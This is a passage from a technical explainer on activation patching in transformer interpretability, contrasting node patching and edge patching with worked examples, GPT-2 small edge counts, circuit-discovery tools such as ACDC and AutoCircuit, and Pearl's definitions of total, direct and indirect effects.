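# Edge attribution and node attribution in patching experiments: what each measures

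## What does a patching experiment do, and what are its nodes and edges?

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network a given behaviour depends on. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves the numbers it computes (its activations), then runs it on a different input and overwrites some of the new activations with the saved ones. If the output changes, the overwritten part held information that affected it. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into descriptions that a person can follow. Researchers mostly apply it to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention as other names for the method.

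Node patching overwrites the output of one part of the network for every later part that takes it as input. Edge patching overwrites it for just one of those later parts and leaves the others with the original. The two can give quite different scores for the same part because of how a transformer's parts are connected.

### The residual stream, drawn as a graph

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, its embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the vector at each position separately. These heads and MLPs are the network's modules. Each module adds its output to the existing vector rather than replacing it, so the vector at each position is a running sum of the embedding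 and the module outputs so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. All processing happens in the modules, which read from the stream and add to it.

Written out, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in each layer so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give it in this form in their survey of the field. The attention term is itself a sum with one entry per head. Standard code hides this, because it stacks the heads' results and multiplies the whole stack by a single matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that cutting the matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same numbers. So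 one head's output is a real quantity, and a researcher can overwrite it alone.

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The first step is also linear. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this linearity to write the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding.

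The input to a head in the tenth layer is a sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the modules in earlier layers. If we draw an arrow for each term in such sums, we get a graph in which every module receives an arrow from every earlier module, however many layers lie between them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the "factorized" view. The usual drawing instead connects every module to one central line, the residual stream. Both drawings describe the same function, though running models pass along a single sum because that takes far less computation than sending each term separately. The arrows also have weights of a sort, which Elhage and colleagues call "virtual weights". They are the product of the matrix with which one layer writes to the stream and the matrix with which a later layer reads from it, and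 they measure how much of the first layer's output the later one picks up.

The modules are the nodes of this graph and the arrows are its edges. An edge runs from a sender to a receiver, which can also be the final output. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no edges join them. In most models, the MLP comes after the heads in its layer, so it receives edges from them.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 156 modules. With the embedding counted as a sender and the final output as a receiver, the model has 11,611 edges. The literature usually gives a higher count because it treats the query, key and value through which each head reads the stream as three separate inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Counted this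 way, the model has 32,491 edges, in line with the 32,000 that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports.

Before a module reads the stream, layer normalisation rescales it by its overall spread, which depends on every term in the sum. Barez and colleagues treat the scale as fixed for a given input, so the contributions simply add up. In a real patching run, however, changing one term also changes the scale applied to all the others, usually by a little.

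### Clean runs, corrupted runs and the logit difference

A common example in this literature comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause, so the task is called indirect object identification. A simple rule solves it: collect the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

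Wang and colleagues score the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, such as "Mary" minus "John". A positive value means that the model gives the right name a higher probability. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Since softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". A module that raises both logits equally, perhaps because it promotes names in general, doesn't change the difference, so the score measures only the choice between the two names.

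The clean run is the forward pass on the original sentence. For the corrupted run, Wang and colleagues keep the template but fill it with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name repeats, so it no longer has one plausible indirect object. The model still produces logits for "Mary" and "John" in this run, but neither name appears in the sentence, so the difference between their logits should average out near zero over many random names.

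The experiment itself is short. Run the network on the corrupted sentence and save the modules' outputs. Run it on the clean sentence, but at the chosen place write in the saved value, and let everything that depends on it recompute. Then compare:

$$\text{effect} = \text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{patched}}$$

where LD is the logit difference. Suppose that overwriting some head brings the difference from 3.56 down to 2.56. The effect is then 1: the patch cost the right answer one unit. A negative effect means that the logit difference went up, so the module had been pushing towards the wrong name. GPT-2 small has such heads. Wang and colleagues found two whose contributions lower the logit of the name they attend to.

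From here on, this report uses clean minus patched for the change, but the original papers do not share a convention. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) takes the absolute value of the change. Conmy and colleagues mainly use the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is never negative. Both methods rank modules or edges by the size of their effect and discard its direction.

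The choice of corrupted sentence also affects what an experiment can find, because patching traces only the difference between the two inputs. A head that detects "a name comes next" gives much the same output for Gary, Nora and Naomi as for Mary and John, so overwriting it changes almost nothing and it scores near zero, even if the model could not do the task without it. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss several alternatives for this task. If the corrupted sentence keeps both names in place and changes only who gives the drink ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"), the experiment traces which name is the indirect object and where it stands. If it changes all the names, as Wang and colleagues did, the experiment traces more of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring and wide ones for confirming a hypothesis.

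### What to write in place of the original value

The replacement value can come from a corrupted run or from several other sources, the crudest being to use zeros. Wang and colleagues tried zeros and got noisy results. They suggest that later modules may rely on a head's average output as a constant, so zeroing the head would also remove that constant, which is unrelated to the task.

So to remove a head, they instead replaced its output with its average over a reference set of sentences. The average keeps only what is constant across the set, so the choice of set matters. Every sentence in the original task contains a repeated name, so an average over those sentences would still carry the information that some name is repeated, which is half the solution. They therefore averaged over the three-name sentences, separately for each template so that each position kept its grammatical role.

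Researchers disagree somewhat about whether means are good enough. Conmy and colleagues prefer the activation from another single input, citing an argument that both zeros and means put the network in states it would never reach. Miller and colleagues consider means and single-input values the two principled choices. Heimersheim and Nanda say that another method, adding random noise to the embeddings, has mostly gone out of use, partly because the network sometimes answers correctly despite the noise.

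The replacement value can change the question that a patching experiment answers. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this in a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the model uses only the token positions from that edge. Replacing the edge's value with zeros removes the positions, so the program needs the edge. Replacing it with the value from another input leaves the positions the same, so the output doesn't change and the edge appears unused. Both results are correct. Whether the edge belongs in an account of the program depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task, which the researcher has to decide because no experiment can settle it.

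### Breaking a clean run or repairing a corrupted one

The patches described so far copy a value from the corrupted run into the clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. The reverse, which they call denoising, is also common. It copies a value from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether this restores the right answer. They warn that the two methods are not symmetric.

Their illustration uses logic gates. Suppose that a module C produces the right answer only if both A and B give it the right input. Corrupting either A or B in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only one of them in a corrupted run does nothing because the other is still wrong, so denoising misses both and finds only C. Now suppose C needs just one of the two. Restoring either is enough, so denoising finds both, while corrupting one at a time does nothing because the other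 still supplies the right input. This second pattern occurs in practice. In GPT-2 small, some heads take over the task only when another head is disabled.

Noising roughly tests whether a module is necessary, and denoising roughly tests whether it is sufficient. Denoising can mislead because a late module's clean value already reflects the computation of every earlier module that fed into it. Restoring that one value may bring back the whole behaviour, which makes the earlier modules look dispensable even though the clean value depends on them. The effects discussed below come from corrupting a clean run unless a study did otherwise.

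### One head, many readers

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this kind of experiment to language models from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. In a standard example from that field, a drug acts on a disease directly but also gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches is a mediator because it affects the disease too. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a language model's input and its output. In one example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", but 31.5% and 2.4% after "The man said that". They then used what is now called node patching. They kept "nurse" in the prompt, set one neuron or head to the value it had taken for "man", and measured how much the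 relative probabilities of the two pronouns changed.

In node patching on a graph as dense as the factorized one, "How much does this head matter?" can mean several things, because each head sends its output to many receivers. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has 28 receivers: the 24 heads of the last two layers, three MLPs and the final output. A head in the first layer has 145. The question could be about the total effect, which is how far the output moves when all the receivers get the corrupted value and the rest of the network adjusts. It could be about the direct effect, which is how far the output moves when only the head's own contribution to the logits changes. It could also be about the effect through any one of the other receivers. These effects can differ. For example, a head might contribute nothing directly to the logit for "Mary" and still matter a great deal, because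 a later head uses its output to find the right name.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to separate these. They overwrote a head's output only on its way to chosen receivers, and worked backwards from the logits to the heads that feed them, then to the heads that feed those. Their version is close to what others call edge patching, and people still confuse the two names. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. In the same year, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It moves through the graph from output to input, corrupts each edge in turn, and permanently removes an edge if corrupting it barely changes the output. The remaining edges form a circuit, a subset of the graph that supposedly carries out the task. On the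 task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

Testing edges one by one takes a separate forward pass for each, which requires a lot of compute with this many edges. Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues replaced the interventions with a gradient-based estimate that scores every edge in the graph using two forward passes and one backward pass.

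## What exactly is overwritten in node patching and in edge patching?

Node patching puts a corrupted value into the residual stream itself. Edge patching puts it into a copy of the stream that only one module reads, while the stream keeps the original value. In both cases, exact tests measure the resulting change in the output, and gradient methods estimate it.

### The two procedures

To patch a node:

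1. Run the network on the corrupted input and save the module's output at every token position.
2. Run the network on the clean input and record the score, such as the logit difference.
3. Run the clean input again. When the computation reaches the module, discard its output and add the saved one to the residual stream instead.
4. Let every later module compute its output from the altered stream as usual.
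5. Record the new score and subtract it from the clean one.

The patch can change only what comes after the module, so everything before it and the other heads in its layer keep their clean values. To test another node, a researcher only has to repeat steps 3 to 5, because one corrupted run yields the outputs of all the modules.

To patch an edge, the researcher picks a sender and a receiver:

1. Run the network on the corrupted input and save the sender's output.
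2. Run the network on the clean input and record the score.
3. Run the clean input again, and let the sender add its ordinary output to the stream.
4. When the computation reaches the receiver, make a copy of the stream for the receiver alone. In this copy, subtract the sender's current output and add its corrupted output.
5. Compute the receiver's output from the copy and add it to the shared stream.
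6. Let the later modules read the shared stream, which holds the sender's original output and the receiver's new one.
7. Record the new score and subtract it from the clean one.

In step 4, the receiver's new input is

$$\text{input}_r' = \text{input}_r - \text{out}_s^{\text{current}} + \text{out}_s^{\text{corrupted}}$$

where $s$ is the sender and $r$ the receiver. Modules after the receiver can still change, but only because the receiver's output has changed. If the receiver is the final output, no modules come after it, and the network simply turns the altered copy into logits.

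Barez and colleagues also define an edge's effect as the clean score minus the patched score, where the patched score comes from a run in which only that edge carries the replacement value. They call this path patching.

### A network with three modules

Suppose a network has three modules, A, B and C, in successive layers, and each outputs a single number. A writes $a = x$, where $x$ is the input. B reads $a$ and writes $b = 2a$. C reads $a + b$ and writes $c = -0.5(a + b)$. The final output is $y = a + b + c$, which we can use directly as the score.

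The clean input is $x = 2$, so $a = 2$, $b = 4$, $c = -3$ and $y = 3$. The corrupted input is $x = 0$, which makes every module write 0, so $y = 0$. There are four ways to give some part of the network A's corrupted value:

| Patch | B reads | C reads | Final sum $a + b + c$ | $y$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | 2 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 − 3 | 3 | – |
| Node A | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 | 3 |
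| Edge A→output | 2 | 2 + 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Edge A→B | 0 | 2 + 0 | 2 + 0 − 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Edge A→C | 2 | 0 + 4 | 2 + 4 − 2 | 4 | −1 |

Patching node A removes its 2 from the stream, so B and C have nothing to work with and the output falls to 0.

Patching the edge A→output changes only the final sum, which no longer includes A's 2. B and C still read $a = 2$ and write 4 and −3.

Patching A→B also has an effect of 2, but the arithmetic is different. B now reads 0 and writes 0 instead of 4, which lowers the output by 4. C still reads $a = 2$, but it also reads B's new output of 0, so it writes −1 instead of −3, which raises the output by 2.

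The effect of A→C is negative. C subtracts half of whatever it reads, so when it reads 2 less, it subtracts 1 less, and the output goes up. A therefore raises the output through two of its edges and lowers it through the third. The node's effect of 3 gives no hint of this. (The three edge effects add up to 3 here because every module is linear.)

Patching node B has an effect of 2, while patching B→output has an effect of 4 and patching B→C has an effect of −2. C has only one outgoing edge, so patching C and patching C→output have the same effect, −3.

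### Why the formula subtracts the current output

If we patch only one edge, the sender's current output is the same as its clean output, because nothing before the sender has changed. With two or more patches, the outputs can differ.

Suppose we patch A→B and B→C together. B reads 0 and writes 0, so the stream that reaches C holds $2 + 0 = 2$. To patch B→C, we subtract B's current output, 0, and add its corrupted output, also 0. C reads 2 and writes −1, and the final output is $2 + 0 - 1 = 1$. If we had instead subtracted B's clean output, 4, which is no longer in the stream, C would have read $2 - 4 + 0 = -2$ and written 1. The final output would then have been 3, the same as in the clean run, and the two patches would wrongly seem to have no effect.

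This comes up constantly in ACDC, the automated search by Conmy and colleagues. The search works backwards and leaves removed edges corrupted, so it has usually cut several of a module's outgoing edges by the time it starts on the incoming ones. Cutting an incoming edge can change the module's output, so the correction for the outgoing edges already cut has to use the output from the current pass.

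### All the edges out of a module, and all the edges into it

If we patch all three of A's edges at once, A still computes $a = 2$, but nothing reads it. B reads 0 and writes 0. C reads A's corrupted 0 and B's new output, also 0, so it writes 0 too. The output is 0 and the effect is 3, just as when we patched node A.

Patching a module's node is the same intervention as patching all of the module's outgoing edges with the same value, whether or not the network is linear. Under both interventions, the first receiver reads a sum of the sender's new value and the clean values of everything else, so it writes the same output. The next module then also reads the same sum under both, and so on up to the final output.

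Patching a node and patching all its outgoing edges should give the same logits up to rounding error, which makes a convenient test of patching code. The set of edges has to be complete, including the edge to the final output and all three inputs of each later head. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has 28 receivers. Of these, 24 are heads with three inputs each and the other four have one input each, so the set contains 76 edges.

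Edges into a module are less simple. Suppose we patch both A→C and B→C with values from the corrupted run. C's input and output are then both 0, so the final output is $2 + 4 + 0 = 6$ and the effect is −3. Patching node C with its own corrupted output must have the same effect, because when both edges are patched, C receives its entire input from the corrupted run and computes the same output as in that run.

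But in node patching we can overwrite C's output with any value. We could use 10, which would give $y = 16$, or C's average output over many inputs. Patching C's incoming edges can only produce outputs that C computes from some input. If C squared its input, for example, no change to its incoming edges could make its output negative.

The difference is clearer when we patch in averages. Suppose that C squares the sum it reads, and that we average over two reference inputs, $x = 2$ and $x = -2$. C reads 6 in the first case and −6 in the second, and writes 36 both times, so a node patch replaces its output with the average, 36. If we instead put the average values of $a$ and $b$ on C's incoming edges, C reads 0 and writes 0.

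Replacement values taken from single inputs can cause a similar mismatch if different edges use different inputs. For example, a module might receive one sender's output from a sentence about Gary and another's from a sentence about Nora, a combination that neither sentence would produce. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore use the same replacement input for every path they patch at once, and recommend this as the default.

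### Where the change goes in a transformer

In a real transformer, layer normalisation comes between the residual stream and the receiver. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Edge patching makes its change before this step, so the network recomputes the mean and standard deviation from the altered sum.

A vector with three entries shows the difference. Suppose the stream is (6, 3, 0), where the sender wrote the 6 and other modules wrote the 3. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.45, so if we leave out the learned scale and shift, the receiver gets (1.22, 0, −1.22). If the sender's corrupted output is all zeros, the sum becomes (0, 3, 0), with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the receiver gets (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71). The second entry changes from 0 to 1.41, even though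 the sender never wrote to it. If we had kept the old standard deviation, this entry would have been only 0.82.

Normalisation counts as part of the receiver. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues include a head's normalisation whenever they include the head. The same goes for AutoCircuit, a Python library for patching experiments that Miller and colleagues released with their paper. In the library's *Autoencoder transformer* code, an MLP's input is described in a comment as coming from "BEFORE layernorm". The last receiver in that code is the end of the residual stream, so an edge to the final output also goes through the last normalisation before the unembedding.

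Edge patching also treats a head's query, key and value inputs as separate receivers. Suppose the last token of a sentence gives 90% of a head's attention to "Mary" and 10% to "John". If we patch the edge from an earlier module to the head's query input, the head may split its attention evenly, but it still copies the same information from each name. Patching the edge to the value input instead changes the information the head copies and leaves the attention at 90% and 10%. The key input also affects attention, by determining how well each earlier token matches the query. To replace the sender's output for the whole head, we have to patch all three inputs.

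Most code computes the query, key and value from a single copy of the residual stream. AutoCircuit requires a model that keeps a separate copy for each of the three in each head, so that a patch can change one of these inputs without changing the others.

Edges can also be split by token position. The residual stream at each position is a separate sum, so an edge connects a sender and a receiver at the same position. According to AutoCircuit's *Graph utils* documentation, a patch covers all positions at once unless the researcher gives a sequence length, in which case each position gets its own set of edges. For a 14-token sentence, this increases the number of edges in GPT-2 small from 32,491 to 454,874.

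### What exact tests cost

Once the clean and corrupted runs are done, an exact test of a node or an edge takes one forward pass. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and 156 modules, so testing every edge takes about 200 times as many passes as testing every module. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding circuits, gives this as the reason exact edge tests scale poorly.

The gap widens in larger models because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of modules. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a language model for writing code. Each of its 40 layers has 40 heads and one MLP, for a total of 1,640 modules. CodeLlama-13B has about ten times as many modules as GPT-2 small and 119 times as many edges. If a forward pass took a tenth of a second, testing every module on one batch of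 sentences with one choice of corrupted input would take less than three minutes, and testing every edge would take about four and a half days.

Some of this work is avoidable. An edge to the final output requires only a new calculation of the logits, with no new pass through the layers. More generally, if the receiver is in the eighth layer, the first seven layers compute the same outputs as in the clean run, so a program can save those outputs and start from them. AutoCircuit has this option and uses it to speed up ACDC. The savings are large because late modules have more incoming edges than early ones. In GPT-2 small, about 77% of the edges end in the second half of the network, and restarting each test at the receiver's layer reduces the computation in the layers for testing all the edges to a little over a third.

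A researcher can also test fewer edges. If a sender's output is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, the subtraction and the addition in the formula cancel, so none of its edges can have an effect on its own. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to attention heads, leaving out MLPs. They score each head with a measure that takes little computation and combines the size of the head's weights with the difference between its clean and corrupted activations. They then drop the low-scoring heads and run path patching on the rest. This made the set of heads to search 56% smaller on average and reduced computation by about 60% to 93%.

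The low-compute score may discard a head that matters, and a discarded head never gets an exact test. In GPT-2 small, Andersen and colleagues found that their score alone kept about 86% of the heads that path patching had picked out. They therefore search every head that either their own score or an older pruning method would keep. The resulting circuits largely overlap with those from ordinary path patching, but saving compute this way means giving up an exhaustive search. Gradient methods avoid the separate passes altogether by estimating the effects instead of measuring them.

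### Patching any set of edges in one pass

The time needed to patch many edges together is a separate matter from the time needed to test each one. Conmy and colleagues have to patch many edges together throughout their search, and so does anyone who tests a finished circuit by corrupting every edge outside it. In Conmy and colleagues' original code, the running time depends heavily on how many edges the circuit includes. Miller and colleagues wrote AutoCircuit to avoid this dependence.

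The library stores the corrupted outputs of all the senders in one table. During the patched run, it fills a second table with the current outputs as the modules compute them. Each receiver has a mask, which is a list with one number for every earlier sender: 1 if the edge from that sender should carry the corrupted value and 0 if it should carry the current one. AutoCircuit's *Patch wrapper*, the code that surrounds each module, then adjusts the receiver's input to

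$$\text{input}_r' = \text{input}_r + \sum_s m_{sr}\left(\text{out}_s^{\text{corrupted}} - \text{out}_s^{\text{current}}\right)$$

where $m_{sr}$ is the mask's entry for sender $s$. With a single 1 in the mask, this is the earlier formula for one edge. In the three-module network, C's input in the clean run is 6. To patch A→C, we set the mask to 1 for A and 0 for B, and the input becomes $6 + 1(0 - 2) + 0(0 - 4) = 4$, as in the table.

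The calculation takes the same time however many 1s the mask contains, because the program multiplies every entry. To compare the two programs, Miller and colleagues ran the full ACDC search on a two-layer transformer with half a million parameters. AutoCircuit was much faster, and its speed didn't depend on the number of edges in the circuit.

Even with the mask, a pass with a thousand edges patched produces one output, which shows only the edges' joint effect. Measuring each edge's effect alone still takes a thousand passes.

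Bhaskar and colleagues use nearly the same formula with the numbers reversed, so that 1 keeps an edge and 0 corrupts it:

$$y_i = f_i\left(\sum_{j<i} z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\right)$$

Here $y_j$ is the current output of an earlier module $j$ (or the embedding), $\tilde{y}_j$ is its corrupted output, $z_{ji}$ is the mask, and $f_i$ is the function the receiver computes. They keep all the earlier outputs in a list and build each receiver's input from it, instead of correcting the finished sum. They also allow mask values between 0 and 1, because they search for a circuit by adjusting the masks gradually.

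It was hard to reach a small circuit with edge masks alone, so the method also gives each node a mask. Each edge's mask is multiplied by its sender's mask, and the edge stays only if both are 1. Setting a node's mask to 0 therefore corrupts all its outgoing edges at once, which is a node patch. This lets the method remove whole unimportant modules instead of removing their edges one by one.

Both versions need a lot of memory because they store every sender's output separately. An ordinary run of CodeLlama-13B holds one stream vector of 5,120 numbers for each token. A table of all the senders' outputs has 1,641 such vectors per token, or about 17 megabytes at two bytes per number. For 1,000 tokens, that is about 17 gigabytes, and AutoCircuit's method needs two such tables.

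AutoCircuit patches the edges whose names it recognises and skips the others without raising an error (a comment in the code lists adding one as still to do), so a typing mistake can look like an edge with no effect. The example on its home page lists three edges to patch in one run, and the second is "MLP 2->A2.4.Q", from an MLP to the query input of a head in the same layer. That edge doesn't exist, because the library only creates edges from earlier modules to later ones and this MLP doesn't come before the head.

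### When the shortcut fails

The subtraction works only if a change in the sender's output changes the receiver's input by exactly the same amount. This is true in GPT-2 because each normalisation is part of a receiver and the stream itself is a plain sum. It is not true in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. According to the documentation of TransformerLens, a library for interpretability experiments, BERT normalises after each attention and MLP step. The step's output is added to the vector and the total is then normalised, so later modules never receive the plain sum.

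In the earlier vector (6, 3, 0), the sender wrote the 6. In a model like BERT, the next module reads the normalised version, (1.22, 0, −1.22). Subtracting the sender's output from this gives (−4.78, 0, −1.22), but if the sender had written 0, the module would have read (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71). The shortcut gives the wrong answer because it subtracts the full 6 after normalisation has already shrunk and shifted the sender's contribution.

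A researcher can still patch an edge in such a model, but the program has to recompute the stream from the sender to the receiver, including every normalisation on the way, while holding the modules in between at their current outputs. The edge is also harder to interpret, because the new normalisation rescales every other sender's contribution. The researcher has to decide whether to count that rescaling as part of the edge's effect.

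The problem is smaller if a model normalises a module's output just before adding it to the stream. For an MLP, the subtraction works again if we count the normalisation as part of the sender and save the output after it. The subtraction still fails for a single head if the normalisation applies to the sum of all the heads in the layer, because changing one head then rescales the others.

The shortcut also fails if an edge includes modules whose outputs need to change with the patch. The indirect object study treated the MLPs between two heads as part of the connection between them, so its version of path patching recomputes those MLPs and takes four forward passes.

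## Which setting measures a total effect, and which a direct effect?

Node patching measures a module's total effect on the output. Patching the edge from the module to the final output measures its direct effect, and patching all its other outgoing edges at once measures its indirect effect. These terms have exact definitions in causal inference, but papers on language models apply them in two different ways. The papers also differ on which modules an effect can pass through and still count as direct.

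### Pearl's definitions

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, so the pill may also lower the risk by preventing pregnancies. The total effect combines the two and depends on how likely the women are to become pregnant. The direct effect is what the pill itself does to the blood, which is the same for everyone.

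Here the cause is a module's output. Let $m$ be its clean value and $\tilde m$ its corrupted value. Let $Z(m)$ be what all the modules between this one and the final output write when it writes $m$, and let $y(m, z)$ be the score when the module adds $m$ to the final sum and the modules in between write $z$. Everything else stays as in the clean run. Pearl subtracts in the other direction, but as clean minus patched his four effects are:

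- Total effect: $y(m, Z(m)) - y(\tilde m, Z(\tilde m))$. The module changes and every later module responds.
- Controlled direct effect: $y(m, z) - y(\tilde m, z)$. The module changes while we hold the modules in between at values $z$ of our choice.
- Natural direct effect: $y(m, Z(m)) - y(\tilde m, Z(m))$. The module changes while the modules in between keep the values they had anyway.
- Natural indirect effect: $y(m, Z(m)) - y(m, Z(\tilde m))$. The module's own contribution stays the same, but the modules in between respond as if it had changed.

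Pearl illustrates the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Without the drug, the patient takes no aspirin. If we hold aspirin at that level and give the drug, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If we instead make the patient take aspirin both with and without the drug, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is positive.

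We measure a controlled direct effect by holding the variables in between constant, which blocks the indirect routes. There is no controlled indirect effect, because a direct route has no variable on it to hold constant. To measure an indirect effect, Pearl leaves the variables free and changes what each one receives from the others. He concludes that choosing a mechanism's inputs may be more fundamental to causation than setting its output. In a network, node patching sets a node's output, while edge patching chooses an input to a node.

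Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. As Vig and colleagues point out, this problem doesn't arise in a neural network, which we can run on the same sentence as often as we like.

### Matching patches to effects

In node patching, every receiver gets $\tilde m$ and every later module recomputes its output, so the patched score is $y(\tilde m, Z(\tilde m))$ and the effect is the total effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) also equates the effect of node patching with the total effect.

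When we patch only the edge to the final output, the modules in between still receive $m$. The patched score is $y(\tilde m, Z(m))$, which gives the natural direct effect. When we patch every outgoing edge except that one, the modules in between receive $\tilde m$, while the final sum still contains $m$. This gives the natural indirect effect.

In the three-module network, module A had a node effect of 3, and its edge to the output had an effect of 2. For the indirect effect, B and C both read A's corrupted value and write 0, but the final sum keeps A's 2. The output falls from 3 to 2, so the indirect effect is 1. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, as Pearl shows they must in a linear system.

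The natural and controlled direct effects of A are also equal, because the final output is a sum and removing A's 2 lowers it by 2 whatever B and C write. The same holds for the logits of a transformer if we ignore the final layer normalisation. It doesn't hold for a receiver in the middle of the network, which may respond to one sender only when another is also active. An edge into such a receiver can have quite different effects in a clean run and in a run where other parts are already corrupted.

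McGrath and colleagues note that a module can have a direct effect only on the prediction at its own token position. The model predicts the word after "gave a drink to" from the stream at "to". A head that writes to the stream at the second "John" may have a large total effect on this prediction, but its direct effect is zero, because at least one later head has to move the information to the position of "to".

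The total and direct effects of a head are equal if no later component depends on its output, according to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). In GPT-2 small, the architecture guarantees this equality only for the last MLP, since even the heads in the last layer feed into that MLP.

McGrath and colleagues' formula for the indirect effect gives the modules in between the values they had on the alternative prompt, where everything before them had also changed. Pearl's definition gives them the values they would take if only the chosen module had changed. The two give different answers for module B. If only B changes, C reads A's 2 and B's 0 and writes −1, so the final sum is $2 + 4 - 1 = 5$ and the effect is −2. If we take C's output from the corrupted run, it is 0, so the sum is 6 and the effect is −1. The difference of 1 comes from the change in A, which also affects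 C.

### Edges to a receiver in the middle

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains the two kinds of patch with a diagram in which A affects B both directly and through C. Overwriting A gives its total effect on B, and overwriting only what passes along the edge from A to B gives its direct effect. This works for any pair of modules, as long as we measure the change at the receiver. In the three-module network, where C is the receiver, patching node A changes C's output from −3 to 0, a total effect of −3. Patching only the edge A→C changes it from −3 to −2, a direct effect of −1.

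Most patching studies instead measure the change at the logits, where the same patch can have a different effect. Patching A→B changes B's output by 4 but the final output by only 2, because C makes up for half of the loss.

The change at the receiver's raw input is the least informative one to measure. Before normalisation, it equals the sender's clean output minus its corrupted output, so it is the same for every receiver at that position, whether or not the receiver uses any of it. To find out whether the change affects what the receiver does, we have to measure something the receiver computes, such as its query, attention pattern or output.

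The heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence use their queries to select it, so Wang and colleagues patched earlier heads' contributions to those queries. They then measured how much attention the copying heads paid to each name and how far the logit difference fell. They describe the experiment as testing a direct effect on the queries and call the effect on the logits indirect.

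Pearl calls an effect like the one measured at the logits a path-specific effect. We define it by choosing which edges may carry the change. Every other edge keeps its reference value, which here is the clean value. For the patch A→B, the chosen edges are A→B and every edge downstream of B, so the change can take any path from B to the logits.

The effect of 2 for A→B therefore combines two paths:

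- On A→B→output, the final sum contains B's new 0, while C still reads B's old 4 and writes −3. The output is $2 + 0 - 3 = -1$, so the effect is 4.
- On A→B→C→output, C reads B's new 0 and writes −1, while the final sum keeps B's old 4. The output is $2 + 4 - 1 = 5$, so the effect is −2.

Separating two paths that share a patched edge requires the general form of path patching described by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, because an edge patch affects both. Their method copies each module, along with everything before it, once for every later module that uses its output. Each path from the input to the output then starts from its own copy of the input, so a researcher can corrupt one copy without changing the others.

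An edge to a middle receiver may score near zero at the logits because the sender hardly affects the receiver, because the receiver hardly affects the output, or because the change cancels out further on. Measuring at the receiver as well shows whether the first reason applies.

### Why some papers call node patching an indirect effect

Vig and colleagues say that overwriting a neuron measures its indirect effect. They follow Pearl too, but they treat the network's input as the cause and the neuron as a mediator between the input and the output.

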